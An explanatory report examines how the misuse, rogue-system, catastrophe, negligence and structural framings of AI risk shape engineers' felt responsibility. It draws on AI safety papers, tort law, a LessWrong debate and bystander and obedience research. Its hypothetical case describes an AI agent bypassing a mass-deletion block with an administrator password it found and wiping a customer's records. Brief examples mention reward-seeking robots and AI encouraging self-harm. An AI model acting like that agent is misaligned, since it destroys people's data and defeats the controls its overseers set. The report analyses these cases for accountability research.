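# How the framing of AI risk affects which practitioners feel personally responsible

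## What are the main ways of describing AI risk, and what does it mean to feel responsible for it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that the development or use of AI systems will lead to harm, from a lost file to the deaths of very large numbers of people. Researchers, companies and governments describe this risk differently, mainly in what they say causes it. A frame is a description that emphasizes one cause and one kind of culprit over others. Some writers argue that the choice of frame affects the people who build AI. An engineer who hears mostly about terrorists and runaway machines may be more likely to conclude that the danger has little to do with their own work than one who hears about skipped tests.

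Five frames recur in the debate. The misuse frame describes harm that malicious people do with AI. The rogue-system frame describes an AI system acting against its makers' wishes. The catastrophe frame focuses on a single dramatic and very large failure. In the negligence frame, harm comes from carelessness, skipped checks and shortcuts in ordinary work. The structural frame attributes harm to incentives and competition, with no single person at fault. The frames overlap, since a rogue system could cause a catastrophe, and competition often leads to shortcuts. In this report, practitioners are all those whose job is to research, build, test or deploy AI systems, including both a contractor who tests a chatbot and the head of a laboratory.

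### Where the frames come from

The idea of a frame comes from the study of political communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what would fix it. He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred the certain option, which saved 200 people, to a gamble with the same average result. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 22 percent preferred the certain one. The experiment measured people's hypothetical choices, not whether they felt responsible for harm. Entman also cautioned that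 a frame in a text may not influence its audience.

An early and much-cited paper in AI research, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), described AI risk in terms of accidents. It defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, "are not careful about the learning process" or make other implementation errors. Its running example was an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. Amodei, Olah and colleagues preferred such cases to the "extreme scenarios" of superintelligent machines that then dominated public discussion, because they thought those scenarios encouraged needless speculation.

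This moved attention from catastrophe to designers' decisions. But the five problems on their list were still research problems, such as how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. An engineer could read the list as unsolved science and see no mistake of his or her own in it. Raji and Dobbe (2024) objected in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that work on AI safety often neglects mistakes in everyday engineering, including validation, integration and maintenance. Some later definitions of accidents exclude carelessness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accidents as happening even though developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. Writers on AI still dispute whether the word "accident" excuses the people who build it.

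By 2019, AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) considered this too narrow and added a structural perspective. They distinguished the three perspectives by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious individual's behaviour, and for accidents, that of an engineer who needs more "patience, competence or caution". From the structural perspective, changing any one person's behaviour often does little to change the risk. They compared the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

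Their main case was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. An accurate account of the crash could focus on the machine, the engineers' decision or the market.

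*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, and labels these causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively. The organizational category comes closest to the negligence frame. It covers weak safety culture, too little investment in safety research and the suppression of staff concerns, with Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as precedents. It also includes a much smaller incident in AI, in which OpenAI researchers cleaning up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train a language model, and the model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight. Since all four sources can lead to catastrophe on this account, describing a risk as catastrophic does not by itself rule out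 carelessness as the cause. The catastrophe frame mostly conveys how large the harm is, and who seems to be at fault depends on what else the speaker mentions.

A more recent scheme, from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, puts less emphasis on carelessness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes are the AI system's own, and they arise because the world is complex. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from incentives and culture.

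Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the countermeasures they require, so leaving out a category for careless developers doesn't mean they denied that such developers exist. They excluded mistakes from the paper's scope because, they argued, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce them. That reduction depends on somebody running the tests, and the negligence frame covers cases where nobody does.

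*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest collection of such schemes. Its March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks that could be classified, it attributes 42 percent to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38 percent to those of humans; the rest are mixed or unclear. Intentional and unintentional causes account for 35 percent each. Only 13 percent of the risks arise before a system's release, while 62 percent arise after it.

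These figures give only limited support to the view that published descriptions of AI risk pay little attention to development work. The "human" category includes terrorists as well as hurried programmers, and a test skipped during development may show up as a failure after release. The database also counts categories in documents, without measuring how often practitioners encounter each one.

### Being responsible and feeling responsible

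*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means contributing to an event, even as a minor cause among many. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position, such as a safety engineer's duty to trace the causes of failures. Legal responsibility, or liability, means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation. A person is morally responsible for an event if they helped to cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others may expect.

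It follows that causing harm is necessary but never enough for blame or liability. An AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot bear duties, liability or blame, so these must trace back to people and institutions.

The Uber crash shows that a party can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. The software, the disabled brake and a safety driver distracted by a phone all contributed to the death. Raji and Dobbe recount that US crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture" because managers could check on drivers but rarely did. Yet, as Porter and colleagues point out, only the driver was held criminally liable, and the company faced no charge.

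Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that preventing a harm, or answering for it, falls to him or her. *Theorizing subjective responsibility at work* (2025), a paper in organizational psychology, defines it similarly, as the experience of feeling obliged to take the initiative, or to take precautions, so that something of value succeeds and errors do not occur. The paper contrasts this with the "objective" responsibility found in job descriptions and reporting lines. In its model, objective responsibility affects felt responsibility through the employee's perception, so a duty that an employee never notices has no psychological effect on that employee. The model is a set of proposals that still need testing. The two kinds of responsibility can differ, as when a manager feels nothing about a faulty release she approved, or a junior programmer loses sleep over a failure for which no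 court or colleague would blame him.

Law also grades fault by state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, ranks purpose and knowledge, which people usually call intent, above recklessness and negligence. A driver who steers at a pedestrian acts with intent. A driver who knows the brakes are failing and drives through a crowded street anyway is reckless, because recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A driver who never has the brakes inspected, and so does not realise they have worn out, is negligent, because he or she should have been aware of the risk. If newly inspected brakes fail because of a hidden flaw in the metal, the result is a blameless accident.

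Under the Code, both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a careful person would act, and negligence is enough for a crime only where the law defining the offence says so. A civil claim for negligence requires less. The injured party must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the kind of harm the duty was meant to prevent.

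The negligence frame is broader than the legal term. In debates about AI, it covers both the engineer who never thought of a danger and the one who saw it and shipped the product anyway, although a lawyer would call the second engineer reckless. The second engineer has more to feel responsible for, and possibly more reason to look for an account in which someone else is to blame.

### One deletion, told five ways

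In a hypothetical case, a software company sells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that tidies customers' online storage. One night the agent deletes seven years of a furniture maker's order records, and the backup turns out to be useless.

A man the furniture maker had dismissed, but whose login still worked, had told the agent to clear everything out. The agent hit a block on mass deletion and, against its instructions, bypassed it with an administrator's password it found in a file. An engineer at the software company had given the agent access to every folder, including the one with the password, because narrower access would have taken another day to set up. A colleague had twice put off testing the backups. The software company had moved the launch up by a month because a rival was about to release a similar product. Other companies were connecting similar agents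 to hospital and bank records.

| Frame | The story | The culprit | Which engineer could recognise himself or herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A vengeful former employee used an AI agent to destroy a firm's records. | The former employee | Hardly anyone, as the culprit. A security engineer might, as the guard who should have stopped him. |
| Rogue-system | An AI agent broke through a block that its makers had set and wiped the records. | The agent | Perhaps the researcher who trained it. The engineer who connected it to the storage can stand aside. |
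| Catastrophe | This time it was a furniture maker. Next time an agent could erase the records of every hospital in the country. | AI in general, or some more powerful future system | Perhaps someone building the most powerful models. An engineer on a storage product has little to go on. |
| Negligence | An engineer opened every folder to save a day, a colleague put off the backup test, and a customer lost seven years of records. | The two engineers | Anyone who has granted broad access to save time or postponed a test. |
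| Structural | With a rival about to launch, the company shipped a month early and the checks fell away. | No single person | The whole team, as people under pressure, and above all the manager who set the date. |

None of the five stories is false, but each emphasizes some facts and leaves out the rest, which is what Entman meant by framing.

The misuse row complicates the argument that blaming malicious users relieves engineers of responsibility. A practitioner can feel responsible for preventing misuse without feeling to blame for it. Shah and colleagues give developers many preventive tasks, including monitoring, restricting access and attacking their own safeguards to find the holes. The negligence row, by contrast, describes something nearly every engineer has done, yet a reader may still decide that it is about other, sloppier people.

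In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in a civil action that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It rules out the rogue-system story as a defence, but it does not directly change what the engineer who opened the folders believes about that night.

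### The claim in three steps

The argument that framing affects responsibility is really a chain of three claims:

1. The frame picks out a culprit.
2. The practitioner does, or does not, see himself or herself in that culprit.
3. The practitioner's felt responsibility changes, and then his or her conduct.

Blaming a group for a risk may not make its members feel responsible, and feeling responsible may not change what they do. Engineers may read a report that blames careless engineers and all be convinced it is about someone else. An engineer may also recognise a shortcut in the report as their own, feel worse, and take it again the following week because the deadline has not moved.

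The evidence is uneven across the three steps of the chain. Published schemes and policy writing can show who or what a frame blames, but little more. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) observes that most popular approaches to AI safety focus on the technology and draw attention away from the workers who design, test and maintain it. That observation about policy does not show how those workers feel. Interviews and surveys can help show whether practitioners think a frame applies to them. Psychological experiments, and the experience of medicine and biology, can help show whether changing a description changes feelings and conduct, though mostly among people who do not build AI. Almost no study has followed practitioners through all three steps.

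## Do words such as "accident", "misuse" and "rogue" excuse the people who build AI?

Programmers were arguing about whether their vocabulary hides their mistakes long before anyone applied the question to AI risk. In 1988 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that they call a bug an error. He argued that "bug" suggests a creature that sneaked into the program while nobody was looking, when the mistake is the programmer's own. He expected the change to have a "profound effect", because a program with a single mistake would now sound wrong rather than almost correct. He gave no evidence that programmers who said "error" took more care.

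In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates them and applies them to AI. First, so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose fault a failure was. Second, developers treat bugs as inevitable. Third, people blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Fourth, software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in their terms of service.

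Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a well-made system that learns from data gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagined a skin-cancer detector that tests suggest will be 94 percent accurate. If it reaches that accuracy, its developers can call every missed cancer an expected error. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, even if the real cause was carelessness. But opinions about which errors are inevitable change as debugging tools improve, and mistakes that programmers once accepted start to look careless.

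### Krueger's objection to "accident"

The best-known version of the argument in AI safety is a short post by the AI researcher David Krueger on LessWrong, a discussion site that many safety researchers use. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), or risk to humanity's survival. Krueger expects that, without regulation, companies will release AI systems recklessly and negligently, as he thinks they would any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. He argues that calling a resulting disaster an accident "absolves" those who researched, developed or released the technology, even though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. In his view, they are not excused by good intentions or by failing to predict exactly how the system would go wrong.

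He thought "misuse" was just as misleading. It suggests that the people behind the technology had evil purposes and got what they wanted, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are "somewhat selfish", he wrote, and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Neither "accident", which suggests the harm was unpredictable, nor "misuse" fits an employee who knew a release was risky and went along with it for a bonus. Krueger later added to the post that he objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options, and less to either word by itself.

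Krueger preferred the structural frame and compared AI risk to climate change. This fits awkwardly with his objection that "accident" excuses individuals, because the structural frame has no individual culprit either.

### Does "accident" mean that nobody is to blame?

Several people who replied to Krueger did not recognise the meaning he gave "accident". Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wrote that he had read the key paragraph repeatedly and could not follow it, since people get blamed for accidents all the time. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, we call it an accident and we blame him. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partially melted down in 1979, had the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. John Wentworth, also a safety researcher, said he usually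 took "accident" to mean a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents.

Olivier Coutu objected to "accident", pointing out that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. He compared it to the plea of a child who has carelessly broken a vase. Byrnes replied that the child is only saying that it wasn't deliberate, and so deserves less blame, or perhaps none. The parents will probably answer that the child should have been more careful, which accepts that it was an accident but still assigns blame. In Coutu's final summary, they agreed that "accident" rules out intent but disagreed about how much blame that removes.

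Sebastian Farquhar suggested that Krueger was describing harm that is negligent but unintended, which falls between "accident" and "misuse". The law distinguishes grades of fault, but "accident" can cover everything short of intent, from a hidden flaw in newly inspected brakes to a driver who knew the brakes were failing. Calling both cases accidents doesn't excuse the reckless driver, but it groups him with the blameless one, which he may welcome.

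Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, gave the reply that influenced Krueger most. Shah argued that when a company has released a product, "accident" sounds more like an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The word "structural", by contrast, suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Shah agreed that "accident" conveys a lack of blame when no product is being released.

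Krueger called this a good point. He still thought the structural description was often more accurate, but he could now see a rhetorical case against using it. He worried that without it, people would decide developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful. If both men are right, the description that best explains why a whole industry cuts corners may also give individual engineers the least reason to feel responsible.

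### What a word means and what it does to the hearer

The vase and nuclear plant examples are about what "accident" means. Evidence of how people use the word can settle that question, and usage seems mixed. Byrnes eventually allowed that people in different regions or professions might hear it differently. How a word changes what people feel is a separate question. Krueger's word "absolves" could mean that the public blames developers less, or that developers blame themselves less. These don't have to go together, since a company can escape criticism in the newspapers while its engineers still blame themselves.

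To find out whether Krueger objected to the word "accident" or to the ideas behind it, Byrnes asked him to imagine a browser extension that replaced the word with a long phrase meaning only that the people who ran the AI did not intend the result. Krueger said he would still object to the articles. He argued that the substitution would cause confusion, because people who use the word often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the outcome. Reading a sample of articles would test that claim, but Krueger gave no examples and said only that the problem came up regularly.

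Another commenter, Evan Murphy, proposed saying "gross negligence" or "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, raised the most serious objection to the negligence frame. He predicted that a machine-learning researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may well think, "I don't feel 'reckless' at my day job, so I'm off the hook". He expected researchers to find nothing negligent in their own thoughts and conclude that the risk was low. He also expected the label to shift attention from the AI system to arguments about whose psychology was at fault. Bensinger thought "accident" might be better because it is vaguer, and that its main flaw is sounding minor, as if someone had broken a plate.

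Bensinger's prediction is plausible because carelessness is hard to notice in oneself. In the hypothetical case of the deleted furniture records, the engineer who gave the AI agent access to every folder probably remembers saving a day, not endangering a customer. But the objection is weaker when the frame describes an act instead of labelling a person. Someone who would deny being reckless might readily admit to having given a program more access than it needed. If so, a negligence frame would work better when it describes particular shortcuts than when it calls people careless, though nobody in the thread discussed that version.

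Krueger's argument implies that replacing "accident" with a harsher word would make developers feel more responsible, while Bensinger's implies that it would give them a new excuse. None of the thread's 41 comments cites a study of how practitioners respond to either word. The last commenter, who agreed with Krueger, was also guessing about how other people feel when they supposed that the accident framing makes it easier for people to sleep at night while they carry on.

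The software writer Hillel Wayne doubts that making programmers feel to blame would do any good. His *Defects are not the fault of programmers* describes how an attacker gained control of a widely used piece of JavaScript code. Everyone who reviewed the incident blamed either the original maintainer for handing the code over or the companies that had installed the update without checking it. Wayne spent two months on his own analysis and found 15 features of the wider system that had made the attack possible and would probably allow another. This is one case, and the count is his own, but it shows how Dijkstra could be right that "error" puts the blame on the programmer and still be wrong to expect fewer errors as a result.

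### The legal version of the argument

Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should examine the AI system or the people who made it. Choi, whose essay on negligence appeared in the last section, objects to several approaches that focus on the system. The European Union's AI Act regulates models partly by how much computation went into training them. Product liability depends on whether the product had a defect. Other proposals would make developers pay whether or not they were careful, or would compare "sentient" AI to a child or a wild animal. In his view, this focus on technology lets engineers "dissociate themselves" from the harm they cause. In a negligence case, a court would instead examine whether the engineers took enough care.

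The deleted furniture records can illustrate how the parts of a negligence claim work in practice. The duty of care is usually easy to establish, because courts now define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others.

Next the furniture maker would have to show a breach, meaning that the software company took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. The standard is objective, so courts judge a newly licensed teenager and a racing driver by the same rule, and Choi expects them to require hobbyists and paid experts alike to know the common techniques of AI work. Following industry custom is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats did without one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost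 little compared with the lost cargo. The same reasoning would apply to a company that skipped its backup tests because its rivals skipped theirs.

The third element is causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness and that it was reasonably foreseeable. The first part looks easy to prove, because the agent could not have found the administrator's password if the engineer had restricted its access. On foreseeability, the company could use the misuse frame as a defence and point to the dismissed employee who gave the order, though Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated malicious hijackers as foreseeable. The company could also use the rogue-system frame and say that the agent acted on its own. Choi finds this defence much less persuasive, since a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably responsible for doing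 so.

Finally, there must be an injury. If the backups had worked, the furniture maker would have had little to sue over, however careless the engineers had been. Even though the records were lost, a court might treat the damage as purely economic and leave it to the contract between the two companies, which may well contain the kind of disclaimer Nissenbaum complained about.

This standard would not help Bensinger's researcher in court, because a judge does not need to know whether an engineer felt careless. But the engineer would not necessarily come to feel careless, since people can lose a negligence case and still be sure they did nothing wrong.

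California's ban on the defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" addresses one of these excuses. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office presented the law as a response to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). However, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code still allows defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the sense of "accident" that Krueger objected to.

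### The case for making developers pay regardless of care

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they should also apply it to the most advanced AI systems, because the questions courts consider in negligence cases are too narrow. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, an AI company that runs the standard tests before a release is unlikely to be liable if a user gets round its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

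Researchers have not worked out how to make advanced AI safe, so following best practice may not be enough. Sometimes the responsible choice is not to release the system, and Weil wants companies to have a financial reason to consider it. He admits that liability has limits, because no one could sue after human extinction and a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose. He would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller harm shows that a company had been risking a much larger one. This would work only if these smaller harms were far more common than the catastrophes.

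Weil's argument also reveals a weakness in the negligence frame. Engineers who think of danger as the result of skipped checks may feel they have done their part once they complete every check, even when no existing set of checks is adequate. Strict liability takes away the defence of having been careful. But the court then has no need to find out who was careless, which Choi wants it to do.

Choi does not always oppose strict liability. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) also aims to move scrutiny from the AI system to the person who builds it, but concludes that strict liability is the most appropriate rule for the near future. He reasons that society does not yet depend on AI as it does on medicine or ordinary software, so it would lose less if liability discouraged some AI services. He expects courts to return to judging fault as AI becomes part of everyday life.

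In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defended negligence, with reservations, as the main basis for AI liability. Negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. It can also cover cases that other rules miss, such as a company that fails to protect a dangerous model from theft. But an injured person may struggle to prove what went wrong inside the company. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury should be free to infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. An injured person could then win a negligence case without identifying any careless act, and the case would draw almost as little attention to individual engineers as one under strict liability. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason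 not to investigate or disclose new risks.

### Does the firm's liability reach the engineer?

In most cases the company would pay for a developer's carelessness. Choi describes two ways the law could treat AI developers. If they remain ordinary employees, their employer shares liability for their carelessness on the job and has strong reasons to buy insurance and defend them in court. An engineer whose shortcut costs the company millions might then pay nothing. Companies might also try to avoid responsibility by hiring contractors for work such as cleaning data. The alternative is to treat developers as professionals, like doctors, each covered by malpractice insurance, though no insurer sells such a policy yet.

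In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma goes further and proposes licensing AI engineers. She argues that the main problem is engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. Her example is the AI tools for COVID-19 that developers rushed out in 2020. They produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and released some in four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in the training and testing and judged that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using them. Under her proposal, professional tribunals could end an engineer's career for such work. A licence would also give engineers grounds to refuse an order to hurry. She criticises Choi for stopping at malpractice liability, which she thinks is unlikely to change how people develop AI unless professional institutions and culture change too.

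Neither Choi nor Sharma presents evidence about how liability or licensing would change what engineers feel. A company that fears lawsuits might make backup tests compulsory, and its engineers would then run them whether or not they felt responsible. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that concentrating on who must pay leaves out other kinds of responsibility, including the duties that come with a role. Conversely, then, an engineer can take the duty to test seriously even if no court would make them pay for neglecting it.

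### Ordinary failings and the end of the world

The catastrophe frame sometimes includes the builders. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far smarter than humans would kill everyone. They believe ordinary people with ordinary failings are bringing this about. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they ask why anyone would build a machine that would kill its own makers. One answer is self-interest. An engineer may think disaster is likely but that their own work hardly affects the odds, and the pay is excellent. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly true but not the main explanation.

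Under the heading "The Banality of Self-Destruction", Yudkowsky and Soares point out that inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. AI differs in that many of its leaders openly admit the danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. They conclude that AI researchers have become used to risks that other engineers would find absurd. They also blame excessive optimism and a failure to imagine real deaths, and call the result "normal human behavior".

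Much of this is guesswork about what other people are thinking, as Yudkowsky and Soares often say. They chose inventors who came to harm, so their examples cannot show how common the pattern is. The comparison with bridges is also loose, because bridge engineers calculate their figures while AI researchers mostly rely on intuition, though Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this makes the situation worse. It is also unclear whether an engineer would read "normal human behavior" as an uncomfortable description of their own working day or as a reason to think that nobody in particular is to blame.

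Yudkowsky and Soares's closest parallel to the argument about "accident" comes from medicine. For more than two decades from the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia, more than a hundred times the later rate. They quote the health-law scholars David Hyman and Charles Silver, who suggest that anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that was good by the standards of the time, and so regarded each death as a tragedy that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. On this reading, competent doctors sincerely but wrongly believed that their patients' deaths were blameless accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the improvement in the 1980s to a simple set of monitoring standards, so the example does not show that a different word for the deaths would have saved anyone.

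## How could a story about the cause of harm change how responsible a person feels?

An anaesthetist in the 1950s who thought of a patient's death as an unforeseeable tragedy had no reason to feel at fault. Psychologists have studied several ways an explanation of harm might make people feel less responsible, and a few ways it might make them feel more responsible. Almost all of their experiments used students or members of the public, who gave strangers electric shocks, overheard an emergency or read about an accident, so any conclusion about people who build AI is an inference.

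### How people switch off self-blame

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a theory of why people with decent moral standards sometimes do terrible things. In his theory, people usually avoid harming others because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards, but this self-censure works only when something activates it. He calls the ways people keep it inactive "moral disengagement". *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight of them, mostly with examples from war, terrorism and executions. Several resemble things people say about AI risk.

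One way people can come to feel less responsible for harm is by displacing responsibility onto an authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they were told were increasingly strong electric shocks, and said he took full responsibility. About 65 percent went on to the strongest shock. When someone else worked the switches and participants only did a supporting task, more than 90 percent stayed to the end. Critics have since questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real. If the results carry over to offices, an engineer could displace responsibility onto the manager who set the launch date, and under the structural frame both could displace it onto the market.

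Bandura also separates a person's duty to superiors from accountability for the effects of their actions. He argues that the most useful subordinates feel a strong sense of duty but hardly any accountability. An engineer could likewise feel very responsible for shipping on time but not at all for what the product does to customers.

Responsibility can also spread among the members of a group. When an organization divides its work into small jobs that each seem harmless, people turn their attention to doing their own job efficiently. Bandura quotes a prison guard who strapped down the prisoner's legs at 126 executions and said, "I wasn't the executioner." In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let participants punish poor work with electric shocks, which the workers never received. Participants punished more harshly when a group set the shock level jointly than when each person set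 it alone. A frame may well have a weaker effect, because it changes only the description of who made a decision, while the experiment changed who really made it.

The evidence on euphemism is more relevant to framing because the description itself varies. Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues in which people behaved much more cruelly when the experimenters gave aggressive acts sanitized names than when they called the acts aggression. His other examples are anecdotes. The nuclear industry has called an explosion an "energetic disassembly", and a driver who demolished a telephone pole told police that the pole "was approaching". The driver's wording shifts blame to an object, as does "the agent wiped the records". But an AI agent, unlike a telephone pole, does select its own actions, so a story about a rogue system can be true and still leave out the engineer who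 gave the agent its access.

People can also make their conduct look better by comparing it with something worse. *The Relationship Between Fear of COVID-19 and Online Aggressive Behavior* describes a questionnaire psychologists use to measure moral disengagement, which asks whether stealing some money is not too serious compared with stealing a lot. Under the misuse frame, engineers can compare themselves with a terrorist. Under the catastrophe frame, postponing a backup test seems trivial compared with the end of civilization. An AI company can also compare itself with a rival it considers more reckless. Bandura notes that people often defend harmful acts by arguing that an adversary would cause more suffering, and that such forecasts leave a lot of room for bias.

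Blaming others works similarly. People see themselves as forced into harmful conduct by provocation or circumstances. In the hypothetical case of the deleted furniture records, the software company's engineers could blame the dismissed employee who gave the order, or even the furniture maker for forgetting to cancel the employee's login.

Under Bandura's theory, the negligence frame should protect felt responsibility better than the other frames, because it names the act and the person who did it. But the theory only explains how people avoid condemning themselves for conduct they would otherwise think wrong. An engineer who never noticed any danger has no self-censure to suppress, so the theory doesn't cover the typical case of negligence in law.

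Feeling responsible may not be enough to change conduct, either. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell from about 65 percent when the victim was out of sight in another room to 30 percent when the participant had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. Bandura cites a 1970 study by Harvey Tilker as evidence that even a strong sense of personal responsibility does little to restrain people who cannot see the harm they cause. Few engineers at a storage company meet a customer who has lost seven years of records. These findings suggest that a frame's effect may depend on whether it includes a recognisable victim as well as a recognisable culprit.

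### Leaving it to somebody else

Bandura's participants caused the harm themselves. Bystander research is about people who did not cause an emergency but could do something about it, which is closer to the position of an engineer who notices that nobody has tested the backups.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms and told them they were joining a discussion by intercom. One participant, actually a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. The students could not hear how anyone else was reacting. Of the 13 who thought they alone were listening, 85 percent reported the seizure before the voice cut out, compared with 62 percent of the 26 who believed there was one other listener and 31 percent of the 13 who believed there were four. Everyone in the first group eventually reported it, compared with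 62 percent in the last.

Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. With several witnesses, no particular person has to act, each can expect only a share of any blame, and each can suppose that someone else is already helping. But the experiment did not show that the students felt less responsible. Many who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Afterwards, the students ticked the thoughts that had crossed their minds, and their answers did not differ between groups. Those who believed others were listening said this had made no difference to them. Darley and Latané allowed that shame or poor memory might have affected the answers. Still, the number of witnesses changed what people did but not what they said they had felt or thought, so a survey that asks practitioners how responsible they feel could miss the same kind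 of effect.

Later research confirmed the basic result and found exceptions. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, summarizes a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida in which people who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 percent of people who were alone helped, against less than 53 percent of those in groups. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled data from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when the bystanders knew one another.

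In one experiment, reported by the British Psychological Society, having another person present reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 percent of those sitting alone went to help, but only 6 percent of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise an emergency as real faster and more clearly when it is dangerous.

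These exceptions complicate the argument about AI, because the catastrophe frame adds danger and the misuse frame adds a perpetrator, and both weakened diffusion in the experiments. However, the participants could see the violent man. A practitioner who hears about a future catastrophe or an unknown terrorist can't see either, and may be as unsure as the students on the intercom whether there is an emergency.

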